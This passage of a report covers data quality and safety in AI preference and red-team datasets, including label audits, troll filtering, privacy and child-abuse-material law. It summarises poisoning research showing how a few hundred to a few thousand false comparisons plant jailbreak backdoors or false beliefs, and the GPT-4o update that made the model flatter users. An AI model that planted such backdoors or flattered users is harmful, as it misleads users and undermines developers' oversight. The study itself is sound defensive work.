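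In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) instead measured how a language model's confidence in a recorded label changed after the model read a similar conversation with its label. They marked comparisons with large shifts as suspicious, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged each one next to the similar conversation that contradicted it most. Gemini found fault with 32% of the suspicious training comparisons, 15% of a random sample of the training data, and 18% of a random sample of the test data.

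AI judges often disagree about these labels too. Song and colleagues had models from Meta and Anthropic check the test data as well as Gemini, and all three agreed on only 48% of pairs. Gemini confirmed 191 errors among the suspicious test comparisons, but all three models confirmed only 38 of those, so the error rate depends heavily on how strict the judge is.

Song and colleagues reversed 2,890 training labels, deleted 974 comparisons and trained a model from scratch on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the original test set was 69.0%, compared with 68.5% for a model trained on the uncorrected data. If 15% of the training labels are wrong, the corrections fixed only about a sixth of them, so a more thorough cleaning might raise accuracy further.

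Two other audits judged the chosen reply on its own, without comparing it to the alternative. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) found factual errors in over 40% of 50 chosen replies. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* examined 4,200 replies that red-teamers marked as the less harmful of two. Only 12% were acceptable refusals or explanations, 44% were still harmful, and the other 45% were harmless only because the model failed to answer properly, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question.

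| Audit | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Pairs where ten reward models on average disagreed with the label | About 25% |
| Song and colleagues | Randomly chosen comparisons that an AI judge found faulty | 15% (training), 18% (test) |
| *Wait, that's not an option* | Chosen replies with factual errors | Over 40% of 50 |
| *Beyond the Safety Bundle* | Less harmful replies that were still harmful | 44% of 4,200 |

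The last two rows show how rarely the red-team data contains a good refusal, which fits Anthropic's account of why its assistant became evasive. They don't measure how often labels are wrong, because when both replies are harmful, a worker can label the pair correctly and still have no good reply to choose.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* also reports a consistency check in which its auditors labelled 400 replies twice. The kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.50, but the totals barely changed. One set had 184 unhelpful replies and 162 harmful ones, and the other had 183 and 170. Individual labels can be unreliable even when the overall percentages are fairly stable.

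Many of the disputed labels may do little damage because the two replies are so similar. *SEAL* (2024) classed 94% of the chosen replies and 90% of the rejected ones as harmless, and 78% of the chosen replies and 70% of the rejected ones as helpful.

The first two rows suggest that roughly 15% to 25% of the labels are wrong and many more are debatable. But both estimates rely on AI models. None of these audits had people rejudge a large random sample of the original pairs, which would be the most direct test.

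### Workers who use chatbots

Anthropic collected its red-team data between November 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A developer that hires crowdworkers today may be paying people for text that a chatbot wrote.

How often workers use chatbots to write their answers depends on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people in mid-2025 to answer a short survey about drones and privacy. The researchers suspected chatbot use by fewer than 10% of people on the research platform Prolific, but by more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic had found most of its workers. These are estimates, because the researchers could not confirm who had used a chatbot. The study covered only survey answers, not conversations with a model.

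Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had paid crowdworkers to write text. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they attributed to chatbots. The figure was 60% among people with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Six of the 44 had kept suspect answers in their data without marking them.

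The most useful evidence of whether people wrote their own text is how they entered it. Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs, and found that copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign that they hadn't. A long, polished answer that appears all at once probably came from somewhere else. Standard attention checks don't help much because chatbots can pass them, although open-ended checks may reveal typical chatbot answers. Software for detecting AI writing is unreliable, especially on short texts.

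Asking people not to use AI may work on some platforms. When Xu and Malkin added this request for 50 people on Prolific, they found no suspected AI use. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting instead. Suspected AI use fell, but the answers got worse.

The evidence is harder to interpret in red-teaming, because a red-teamer may have a legitimate reason to paste in a jailbreak from the internet or reuse part of an earlier attack. A developer could ask people to say where pasted text came from and treat only unexplained pasting as suspicious. It should also tell workers what it records, as Xu and Malkin did.

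Chatbot-written attacks would reduce the variety that developers pay people for. Velutharambath and colleagues found that researchers' most common worry about the text itself was that chatbot answers are too alike. A developer that wants model-written attacks can generate them itself for much less, and will then know which ones a model wrote.

Chatbots also undermine Anthropic's method of choosing people by their writing. A sophisticated conversation was a sign of effort in 2022, but now it may show that someone is good at using a chatbot. A developer that rewards polished writing could therefore select people who rely on chatbots, even though it wants to avoid them.

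The choice between two replies is even harder to protect from chatbot use. A worker can show both replies to a chatbot and click the one it recommends, leaving no pasted text in the developer's interface. Switching tabs before each choice would be a clue, but a worker could avoid this by using a second device. Known-answer items could help if they included pairs that careful people judge correctly but popular chatbots get wrong. The developer would have to replace these items as chatbots improved.

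## Keeping malicious and misleading input out of the training signal

Unlike a worker who copies a chatbot's choice, trolls and poisoners are trying to change what the assistant learns. The best-known story about them concerns Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging apps in March 2016. Within hours, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

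### What Tay did and didn't learn

People usually say that trolls talked to Tay and it learned their views. This is the account in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harm involving AI. Microsoft encouraged it at first, saying in its initial statement that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016, in *Fortune*). Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, also wrote that Microsoft had programmed Tay to learn from its interactions.

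But many of the offensive posts involved no learning, because Tay repeated whatever came next when someone told it to "repeat after me". The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) pieced together a timeline from posts on Twitter and the message board 4chan. Trolls on 4chan had been targeting Tay since about 11 a.m. but showed no sign of knowing how it worked. Shortly before 5 p.m., one user found the command by chance, and five minutes later another posted instructions for using it.

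The blog's author first wrote that Tay absorbed this text and reused it in later conversations, but withdrew the claim the same day after finding no evidence for it. The author had no access to Tay's code, so it is still unclear whether the claim was true.

Some of Tay's offensive replies were not prompted by the command. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". The AI Incident Database attributes this reply to language Tay had picked up from trolls. Exploring Possibility Space treats it as a typical mistake by a program that joins related words without understanding them. Tay's original training material is another possible source. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft built Tay from anonymized public data and material written by comedians.

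Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blames "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited a vulnerability. It states that the company expected Tay to improve through contact with more people, but does not specify whether Tay updated itself during the day or staff planned to retrain it later. Tay is therefore good evidence that a public chatbot attracts trolls, but weak evidence that trolls can corrupt a chatbot through its training data. The difference matters because filtering the training data would not have stopped Tay from repeating what people told it to repeat.

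Microsoft had filtered Tay's output, run user studies and stress-tested it before the launch, but none of this revealed the problem. Nor did XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that already had about 40 million users in China.

Exploring Possibility Space also quotes an anonymous developer whose chatbot did seem to learn from abuse. The bot began making racist remarks a day or two after going live, and judging from the logs, one particularly hostile person was responsible. If a few people cause most of the damage, looking for them may work better than judging each message separately.

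### Experiments with simulated trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this idea at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using a benchmark called SafetyMix. The task was to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages when some of the labellers were lying. They took correctly labelled messages from the Build it, Break it, Fix it project, divided them among imaginary users with about ten messages each, and falsified some of the users' labels. They used only 200 messages per training run because a larger set would have made the task too easy.

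Helpers labelled everything correctly. In each experiment with trolls, half of the users were helpers and the other half were trolls of one type:

- Standard trolls wrote ordinary messages and gave the wrong label 80% of the time.
- Master trolls did the same with difficult messages, such as insults that contain no swear words.
- Lazy trolls gave random labels 80% of the time.
- Safe trolls marked everything safe, and unsafe trolls marked everything unsafe.
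- Gaslight trolls wrote only subtle unsafe messages and marked them all safe.

To find suspect messages, the researchers split the training data into parts. They trained a classifier on all but one part, had it label the remaining part, and repeated this for every part. They could then remove each message whose label the classifier disagreed with, remove everything from users with too many disagreements, or do both. For comparison, they also removed exactly the false labels, which is possible only in a simulation. The table shows the final classifier's error rate, with safe and unsafe messages weighted equally as groups, so guessing would give 50%.

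| Type of troll | Ordinary training | Suspect messages removed | Suspect users removed | Both removed | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

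Against standard trolls, judging both the message and the user closed most of the gap between ordinary training and perfect removal of false labels. Removing whole users worked less well alone, because even a standard troll labels one message in five correctly, and removing the troll discards those labels too. Perfect removal still left an error rate of 8% instead of 4%, because about 40% of the labels were false, and removing them left much less training data.

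Filtering also removes good data when everyone is honest, as the first row shows. With standard trolls, the combined method caught 83% of the messages it should have removed, but nearly half of what it removed was good data. Developers use free-form collection to get unusual messages, and the good data lost is likely to include some of these, because a classifier is more often wrong about things it has rarely seen.

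No method beat ordinary training against gaslight trolls, and most made things worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the data had no subtle unsafe messages with correct labels. The classifier therefore had no examples from which to learn that the trolls' labels were false. More than two-thirds of the messages it removed as suspect were good. Software can't solve this using only the users' own labels, so a developer has to add some subtle examples labelled by its own staff.

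The assumption that half of users are trolls is extreme. A developer with a smaller share of trolls would start with a lower error rate and gain less from filtering, but would still lose some honest data.

### Scoring a message by its author's record

Removing a user completely is a drastic step, so Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method. It gives each message a score that depends partly on the message and partly on the user's record:

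score = a × f + (1 − a) × g

Here f is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label. If the classifier gives a message a 55% chance of being unsafe, f is 0.55 if the user marked it unsafe and 0.45 if the user marked it safe. g is the average f of the same user's other messages, and the developer chooses a, the weight on the message itself. Training excludes messages that score below a threshold.

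Suppose a is 0.5 and two users send the same message with the same label, so f is 0.55 for both. The first user's other messages average 0.9, and the second user's other messages average 0.3.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Half of f | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Half of g | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Score | 0.725 | 0.425 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the developer keeps the first user's message and drops the second's. The second user can still contribute when the label is clearly right, since a message with an f of 0.95 would score 0.625 and stay in.

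The formula gives the per-message method when a is 1, because the user's record then has no effect, and it uses only the record when a is 0. Later in the paper, Ju and colleagues contradict this by writing that setting a to 0 gives the per-message method. Anyone reusing their settings should check which version the code follows.

The soft score did no harm when all the users were helpers, with an error rate of 4%. It cut the error to 15% for standard trolls and 14% for master trolls, but made almost no difference for unsafe trolls, where the error was 21%.

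The researchers also tested the method on 527 real messages from 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3, and it found low-quality messages better than the per-message method did. This test was easier than it sounds because the users had not labelled their own messages, so it measured how well the method found bad messages rather than false labels.

Any score based on a person's record has two weaknesses. A troll can open a new account and start with no record, and someone who sincerely disagrees with most people about what is insulting will look like a troll. A developer should read a sample of what the filter removes, especially from people who disagree with the classifier on only one subject.

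### What BlenderBot 3x learned from the public

Meta used this kind of filtering in BlenderBot 3x, a version of its chatbot trained on the public's conversations and feedback. Users could give a reply a thumbs up, or a thumbs down with a reason. Before training on these reactions, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge some of the same replies, with three people voting on each.

| User's reaction | Replies that crowdworkers judged good |
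|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down, other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, off topic | 38.4% |

Users flagged 2,272 replies as inappropriate, and crowdworkers judged 54% of them bad, about three times the rate among replies with no reaction. The flags were therefore useful, but if Meta had treated each one as proof, it would have taught the bot to avoid many acceptable replies. The crowdworkers may also have missed some problems that were obvious to the person in the conversation.

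The researchers trained a reward model on 94,428 reactions from users. Removing everyone whose feedback disagreed too often with the model's predictions raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered feedback brought that to 89.2%. Paying for a smaller set of careful labels therefore helped much more than filtering a large set of free ones, though the test favoured the paid labels because it used replies on which three crowdworkers had agreed.

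For the final model, the researchers used a reward model and an updated safety classifier to label the bot's past replies as good or bad. They trained the bot to imitate the good replies and avoid the bad ones, but discarded replies labeled good if they came from users whose conversations included unsafe messages. They repeated the process twice, using only replies that the reward model had labeled with more than 80% confidence.

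Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of the original bot's replies good. The figure rose to 88.7% after one round, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. All the test conversations were harmless up to that point, so the improvement doesn't show how the bot would handle trolls. Public users gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of the new bot's replies, compared with 2.12% of the old one's.

Experiments on a smaller version of the bot show where the improvement came from. The scores below are the share of replies that the reward model approved, so they favour methods that used that model.

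| Training data added | Replies approved |
|---|---|
| None (original bot) | 83.3% |
| Everything people wrote, as text to imitate | 79.0% |
| Users' thumbs up and down, used directly | 85.1% |
| Labels from a reward model trained only on users' feedback | 89.5% |
| Labels from the full reward model | 90.4% |

Training the bot to imitate the public made it worse. Users' reactions helped only a little when used directly, because they covered few replies. They helped much more when a reward model was trained on them and used to label the remaining replies, which also reduced the effect of some individual errors.

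Training on better feedback did not make the small bot safer. In the most adversarial conversations, the share of its replies that were safe fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues then trained it to change the subject when a conversation turned unsafe. When it always used the same stock sentence, 99.4% of its replies in those adversarial conversations were safe, but it used the sentence so often in other conversations that its approval rate under the reward model fell to 39.7%. The researchers fixed this by varying the sentence to mention the topic and by training the bot not to use it in harmless conversations. After these changes, 99.6% of its replies in the adversarial conversations were safe, and its approval rate rose back to 90.4%.

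### How little poisoned data it takes

Most trolls want to amuse themselves, and their false labels bias the model in many different ways. Someone who poisons data has a specific aim, and may label honestly whenever a false label wouldn't serve it. One possible aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour a model shows only when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who poisoned Anthropic's published red-team data with a backdoor meant to make an assistant comply with any harmful request that included a trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) lowered the preference model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from about 75% to 44%. Poisoning 4% lowered it to about 30%, so the preference model usually favoured the more harmful reply.

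Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed normal even with 10% of the data poisoned, so a developer that runs only its usual tests would not notice the poisoning.

Corrupting the finished assistant was much harder. The backdoor survived RLHF only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, or roughly 2,100 in this dataset. Poisoning 3% was enough if the developer trained for twice as long or the attacker targeted a single subject. The assistant with 13 billion parameters was no more resistant than the one with 7 billion. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists small amounts of poison because it already has to work despite frequent disagreement among honest annotators.

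They consider 5% probably impractical for a real attacker, but that depends on how the work is divided. The 50 or so people who wrote most of the Anthropic project's attacks each wrote about 1.6% of the total on average. If the comparisons were split the same way, one of them could have passed the 0.5% mark alone, and three together could have come close to 5%. The experiment also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the same prompts for the preference model and for RLHF, both of which a developer can change.

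*Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned comparisons were enough to make a reward model favour replies that mention a chosen person or thing. An attacker may not even need to be an annotator. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues used only the prompts and votes available to any user, and got false facts, fake financial news and insecure code into a small model with hundreds of interactions.

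Hillel and colleagues also tested the upper limit of such attacks by putting false statements directly into the training data, where they made up 10% of 2,000 examples. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%. The 97% and 93% rates don't describe a realistic attack on a popular chatbot, because a single user would find it very hard to supply 10% of the feedback.

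Researchers disagree about how much a large developer's size protects it from poisoned data. If the share of poisoned data matters, as Rando and Tramèr's results suggest, millions of honest votes will dilute a few hundred dishonest ones. But Hillel and colleagues cite research in which the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, and in that case a larger dataset would be no safer. Nobody has published a test on feedback at the scale of a major chatbot.

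*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that an attacker can often get the same reward model with fewer false labels than earlier methods used, which is another reason not to treat any of these figures as a safe limit. It also cites earlier work in which existing defences gave only limited protection.

Some developers skip the separate preference model and train the assistant directly on comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this method on two models, with 10% of the comparisons poisoned to favour replies that were negative about AI. After training, the share of poisoned pairs in which the model preferred the planted reply rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for one model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for the other. Both models' scores on an ordinary benchmark still improved. The negative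 attitude appeared less reliably in their answers to new prompts, so a model that learns to prefer one of two given replies won't necessarily write that kind of reply itself.

Training on tasks that a program can check avoids outside labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one such method as essentially immune to poisoned preference labels because it doesn't use any. But *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) found that a small amount of malicious data among the tasks could still plant a backdoor.

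Researchers are also looking for training methods that tolerate false labels. *TPO* (2026), for example, tests its method with 10% to 40% of the training labels reversed. It tunes the method's settings on clean data, so a developer copying this approach would first need a set of trustworthy labels.

### When sincere feedback misleads

In April 2025, OpenAI had a problem with user feedback that no troll filter would have caught. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter people, agree with their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI calls this sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

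OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model update increased sycophancy. OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

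This can happen without any false votes. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give a frank reply or a flattering one. The scores in this example are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its own.

| | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| User feedback | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total with 10% weight on feedback | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Total with 40% weight on feedback | 0.68 | 0.72 |

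The flattering reply wins once feedback has more than a third of the weight. The votes and the main signal are the same in both cases.

OpenAI's account is an early assessment that also lists fresher data and changes to memory as possible contributors. OpenAI tested each change separately, and each looked beneficial. The evidence doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the votes. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more bluntly attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

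Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results from users. The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to get good ratings would also do well in the trial.

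OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday, the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, to test for sycophancy, and to give more weight to what expert testers notice.

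Per-user filtering could have made this worse. It treats people as reliable when their votes match everyone else's, so if most people reward flattery, it will classify the few who mark it down as unreliable.

### Layers of defence

Each of these defences stops some kinds of bad input and lets others through.

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each person's share of the data | One prolific liar | Groups, and people with several accounts |
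| Have different people write the prompts and choose the replies | Someone who plants a prompt and rewards the reply they want | People who work together, and mistakes that most people make |
| Remove messages with suspect labels | Obvious false labels | Subtle harm that users mark safe |
| Score people on their record | Repeat offenders | New accounts, and people who rarely lie |
| Add examples labelled by trusted staff | Subtle harm that users mark safe | Subjects that staff didn't think of |
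| Use new prompts for RLHF | Backdoors that need the same prompts in both stages | False preferences that affect ordinary prompts |
| Test the finished assistant's behaviour | Known problems, such as flattery | Backdoors with an unknown trigger |
| Release gradually and keep the old version | Problems that users notice and report | Problems that users enjoy |

The second defence, from Rando and Tramèr, is to have one person write the prompt and another choose the reply. This would make poisoning harder, but a second person would have to read each hostile conversation. Anthropic let the same person do both and got good results. A developer could split the job for only a random sample of conversations, which would still deter people who know about it.

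Random checks usually catch people who lie all the time but miss those who lie occasionally. Suppose two honest people agree on 70% of comparisons, which is close to the rates developers have reported, and staff have someone else redo 20 of each contributor's comparisons. An honest contributor will match on about 14 of them. Someone who always picks the wrong reply will match on about 6, which is easy to spot, but someone who lies one time in ten will match on about 13. Telling that person from an honest one with any confidence would take roughly 1,000 repeated comparisons, and few contributors make that many.

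A developer with a limited budget should concentrate its checks on rare subjects and on choices that strongly contradict the preference model, where a few false labels could do the most damage. Staff should read these examples instead of deleting them automatically, because they will include both the most harmful labels and some of the most informative ones.

Developers should treat public votes separately. They can use votes to find replies worth a closer look and then pay people to judge those replies, as Meta did. If they also use votes as a reward, they should limit the votes' weight and test the result with measures that don't depend on votes.

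When a problem appears only after training, the developer has to find the data responsible, remove it and train again. It can do this only if it has recorded which person, collection round and model version each comparison came from. Scoring people on their past contributions requires the same information, so a developer that wants to catch trolls has to keep each contributor's messages linked, even if it never learns their names.

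## Personal data, illegal material and releasing the dataset

Linking each contributor's messages makes a collection more sensitive. One message that mentions a street or a first name reveals little, but several hundred from the same person may be enough to identify them. A developer therefore has to decide what to remove, who may read the rest, and whether to publish any of it.

### How personal details get in

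Contributors type in some of the personal details themselves. Someone who wants help with a CV may paste in their home address, or the sender's address when they want help answering an email. Models also reproduce details from their training text, which includes names and phone numbers from the web. They generate false details too, and may give a believable street and town when asked where a stranger lives.

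Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks, about 2.4% of the total, aimed at getting personal information out of Anthropic's models. The red-team data contained addresses, phone numbers, and passport, driving licence and Social Security numbers, some written by the red-teamers and some by the models. The researchers looked up one address and found that it didn't exist and had no public connection to the person named. They could not easily check the Social Security numbers. Hundreds of millions are in use, so even an invented one may belong to somebody.

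They therefore removed everything their filter caught, including details that looked invented. This was sensible because readers of the published data couldn't tell recalled details from invented ones either, and a false address next to a real person's name can still cause trouble for whoever lives there.

### What pattern filters miss

The filter was a regular expression, which describes the shape of a piece of text. It looked for US addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, dates close to a word such as "born", and numbers laid out like Social Security or payment card numbers. It even allowed for letters that look like digits, such as O for zero. These invented examples show the limits of this kind of filter:

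| Text | Caught? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18 Orchard Street, Springfield, IL 62704 | Yes | It has a state abbreviation and a five-digit postcode |
| 18 Orchard Street, Springfield, Illinois | No | It has neither |
| 14 Mill Lane, York YO1 7AB | No | The filter doesn't cover British addresses |
| A phone number spelled out in words | No | It contains no digits |
| "I'm the only dentist in our village" | No | The facts identify the person, and no pattern describes them |

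Staff then read a sample of the conversations that the filter had flagged. This shows how often the filter raises false alarms, but not how often it misses personal details. To estimate that, they would need to read conversations it had passed. If they read 300 of these at random and found no personal details, about 1% of the passed conversations could still contain some, or about 390 in a collection of this size.

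Deleting whole conversations that contain personal details also skews the data. It removes attacks that got a model to reveal an address, but may keep attacks the model refused, since those may contain no address. The published data may therefore make the models look better at protecting privacy than they were. Replacing each detail with a realistic dummy, such as a phone number reserved for fiction, would protect people equally well and keep the conversation.

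Many collectors now also use software that recognises names and places from context. Zhao and colleagues used such software and their own rules on WildChat, and replaced users' IP addresses with codes. A language model can check a whole conversation for combinations of facts that could identify someone, such as being a dentist and living in a particular village. But the same ability also helps anyone trying to identify people in published data. A developer that uses another company's model for this check also has to send that company the unfiltered text.

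The timing of filtering also matters. Anthropic filtered its data before publication and kept the raw version. Xu and colleagues report that Meta removed identifying information from BlenderBot 3's conversations before crowdworkers judged them and before any training. Filtering this early means fewer people see the information and the model is less likely to memorize it.

### What people agree to

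Consent and privacy are easier to handle with paid contributors, because they read instructions before they start and know that the developer wants their conversations. Google used consent forms for the people who talked to LaMDA. Anthropic told its red-teamers that it would use their conversations for research on making models less harmful and might publish them without names. It also warned them not to include personal information about themselves.

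People can't easily withdraw their consent once a dataset is released. The documentation that Ganguli and colleagues published with their data includes a standard question about whether people could later withdraw, but the answer mentions only that they could contact the researchers, for example by email or Slack. Anthropic doesn't plan to update the dataset, and even if it did, it couldn't recall copies that other people had downloaded. Developers should explain this limit before people agree to take part, and could give them a few weeks after their last session to withdraw.

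Users of Meta's BlenderBot 3 had to accept terms that allowed the release of selected conversations for research, and they agreed not to enter personal information. The dataset includes only people who chose to share their conversations. It contains more than 353,000 conversations, with 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Asking permission therefore didn't prevent Meta from collecting a large dataset, although people who agree to publication may avoid the private subjects that others bring to a chatbot.

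The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab built its chatbot Lee Luda by reusing private conversations without proper consent. The messages came from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. People had uploaded them to Scatter Lab's other apps, one of which analysed couples' conversations for signs of affection. Lee Luda had the personality of a 20-year-old student and chose its replies from about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written, so it could repeat a real person's words to a stranger. Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 and withdrew it after about three weeks, amid complaints about privacy and hateful remarks.

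In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. It found that the company had used some 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Users had accepted a privacy policy that mentioned developing new services when they logged in to the earlier apps, but the commission decided that this wasn't consent for a chatbot. The company had also posted more than 1,400 of the sentences on the code-sharing site GitHub.

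Better wording would have solved only part of the problem, because only one of the two people in each uploaded conversation had used the app. The same problem arises whenever someone pastes a friend's message into an assistant. The user can agree to training on their own words, but the friend doesn't know about the request for consent.

### Training on users' chats

The main companies now use account settings to get permission to train on users' chats. Anthropic used to leave consumer chats out of training unless users gave feedback or its safety systems flagged the conversation. In August 2025 it announced that people on its Free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose whether to allow training on their chats. The switch it showed them was on by default. If they left it on, Anthropic could train on their new chats and any old ones they resumed, and could store them for up to five years instead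 of 30 days.

Under the terms in force in late 2025, OpenAI also trained on conversations from ChatGPT's individual plans unless users opted out. Google used Gemini chats while the user's setting for saving activity was on. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google could keep it for up to three years, even if the user deleted their activity. Anthropic and OpenAI did not train on business customers' data by default. All three companies can change these terms, so the current versions may differ.

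A data-sharing setting that is on by default collects much more data than one that is off by default, because many people never change it. For the same reason, leaving it on is weaker evidence that someone agreed to share their data than turning it on. Turning it off later stops future training on their chats, but it can't remove what an existing model has already learned. A developer that wants clearer consent could ask separately whether it may train on the chats, whether staff may read them, and whether it may publish them, since someone might accept the first and refuse the other two.

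### Material that is illegal to produce or keep

Developers can't lawfully collect some material even if everyone involved agrees, and the clearest example is child sexual abuse material. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that creating or possessing such material is illegal in the UK whether it shows a real child or one generated by software. An ordinary red-teamer who gets such an image from a model has therefore helped to create illegal material, and the developer that saves the conversation possesses it.

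Developers have had to test their safeguards indirectly. For example, they can check that a filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, but they can't let the request through to see what the model would do. A safeguard that has never been tested against a real attempt may have weaknesses that only offenders discover.

#### The United States

US federal law gives developers no clear protection for this kind of testing. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a proposal from Stanford researchers for a safe harbor rule that would let companies test their models rigorously without fear of prosecution. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow, argued for it again in the *New York Times* in January 2026, after the chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of people without their consent. She urged Congress to hold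 hearings immediately, according to her Stanford HAI page, *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

She argues that the law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, so companies avoid the tests. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI, which makes Grok, has much interest in making its model safer. A safe harbor would remove one obstacle to testing without giving a careless company a reason to test.

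Pfefferkorn's *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* describes a criminal case about wholly AI-generated material that showed no real child. The judge dismissed the possession charge but left three others in place, and the government appealed. The ruling offers developers little because it protects what a person keeps privately, which is very different from a company paying people to produce such material and storing it on its servers. Sending the material to someone else can also still be a crime.

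Online platforms must also report child sexual abuse material that they find on their services. In an earlier legal analysis, Pfefferkorn expected platforms to report AI-generated images along with real ones and leave the authorities to tell them apart. Developers that collect organic conversations need a reporting procedure before they open the service.

Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would encourage developers to find, remove and report known abuse images in the datasets they gather for training. The bill would help keep such images out of training data, but it would not provide a safe harbor for testing what the finished model can produce.

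#### The United Kingdom

In the UK, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a government minister make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test whether technology can create prohibited material. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and make it an offence to break the conditions. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, under rules that prevent leaks and protect the researchers' well-being.

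This power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it gives UK developers no new freedom to run these tests until the minister makes the regulations and then approves each organisation. The government does not appear to have published any regulations yet.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence targets offenders who adapt models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. Authorised testers could be allowed to possess such tools to study them.

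The scheme covers offences involving text as well as images, including publishing obscene articles, sending indecent messages over a public network and possessing advice on how to abuse children sexually. A red-team project that collects only written conversations could therefore end up with a transcript that is illegal to keep.

It is less clear whether the scheme would help a developer gather training data. The Act defines the permitted activity as testing technology and anything done "in connection with" the testing. Storing a result long enough to fix a safeguard may fit that definition, but keeping thousands of results to train a preference model is harder to describe as testing. Developers would need the regulations to clarify this.

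### Keeping forbidden subjects out

An open instruction to make a model behave badly will lead some people to forbidden subjects. Anthropic's reviewers tagged a few of the 2022 attacks as involving child abuse, although nobody had assigned the topic. A developer can reduce the risk in several steps:

1. The instructions list the forbidden subjects and explain that an attack on one of them earns no extra credit.
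2. A classifier checks each message before the model sees it. If it detects a forbidden subject, the software ends the conversation without generating a reply and still pays the contributor.
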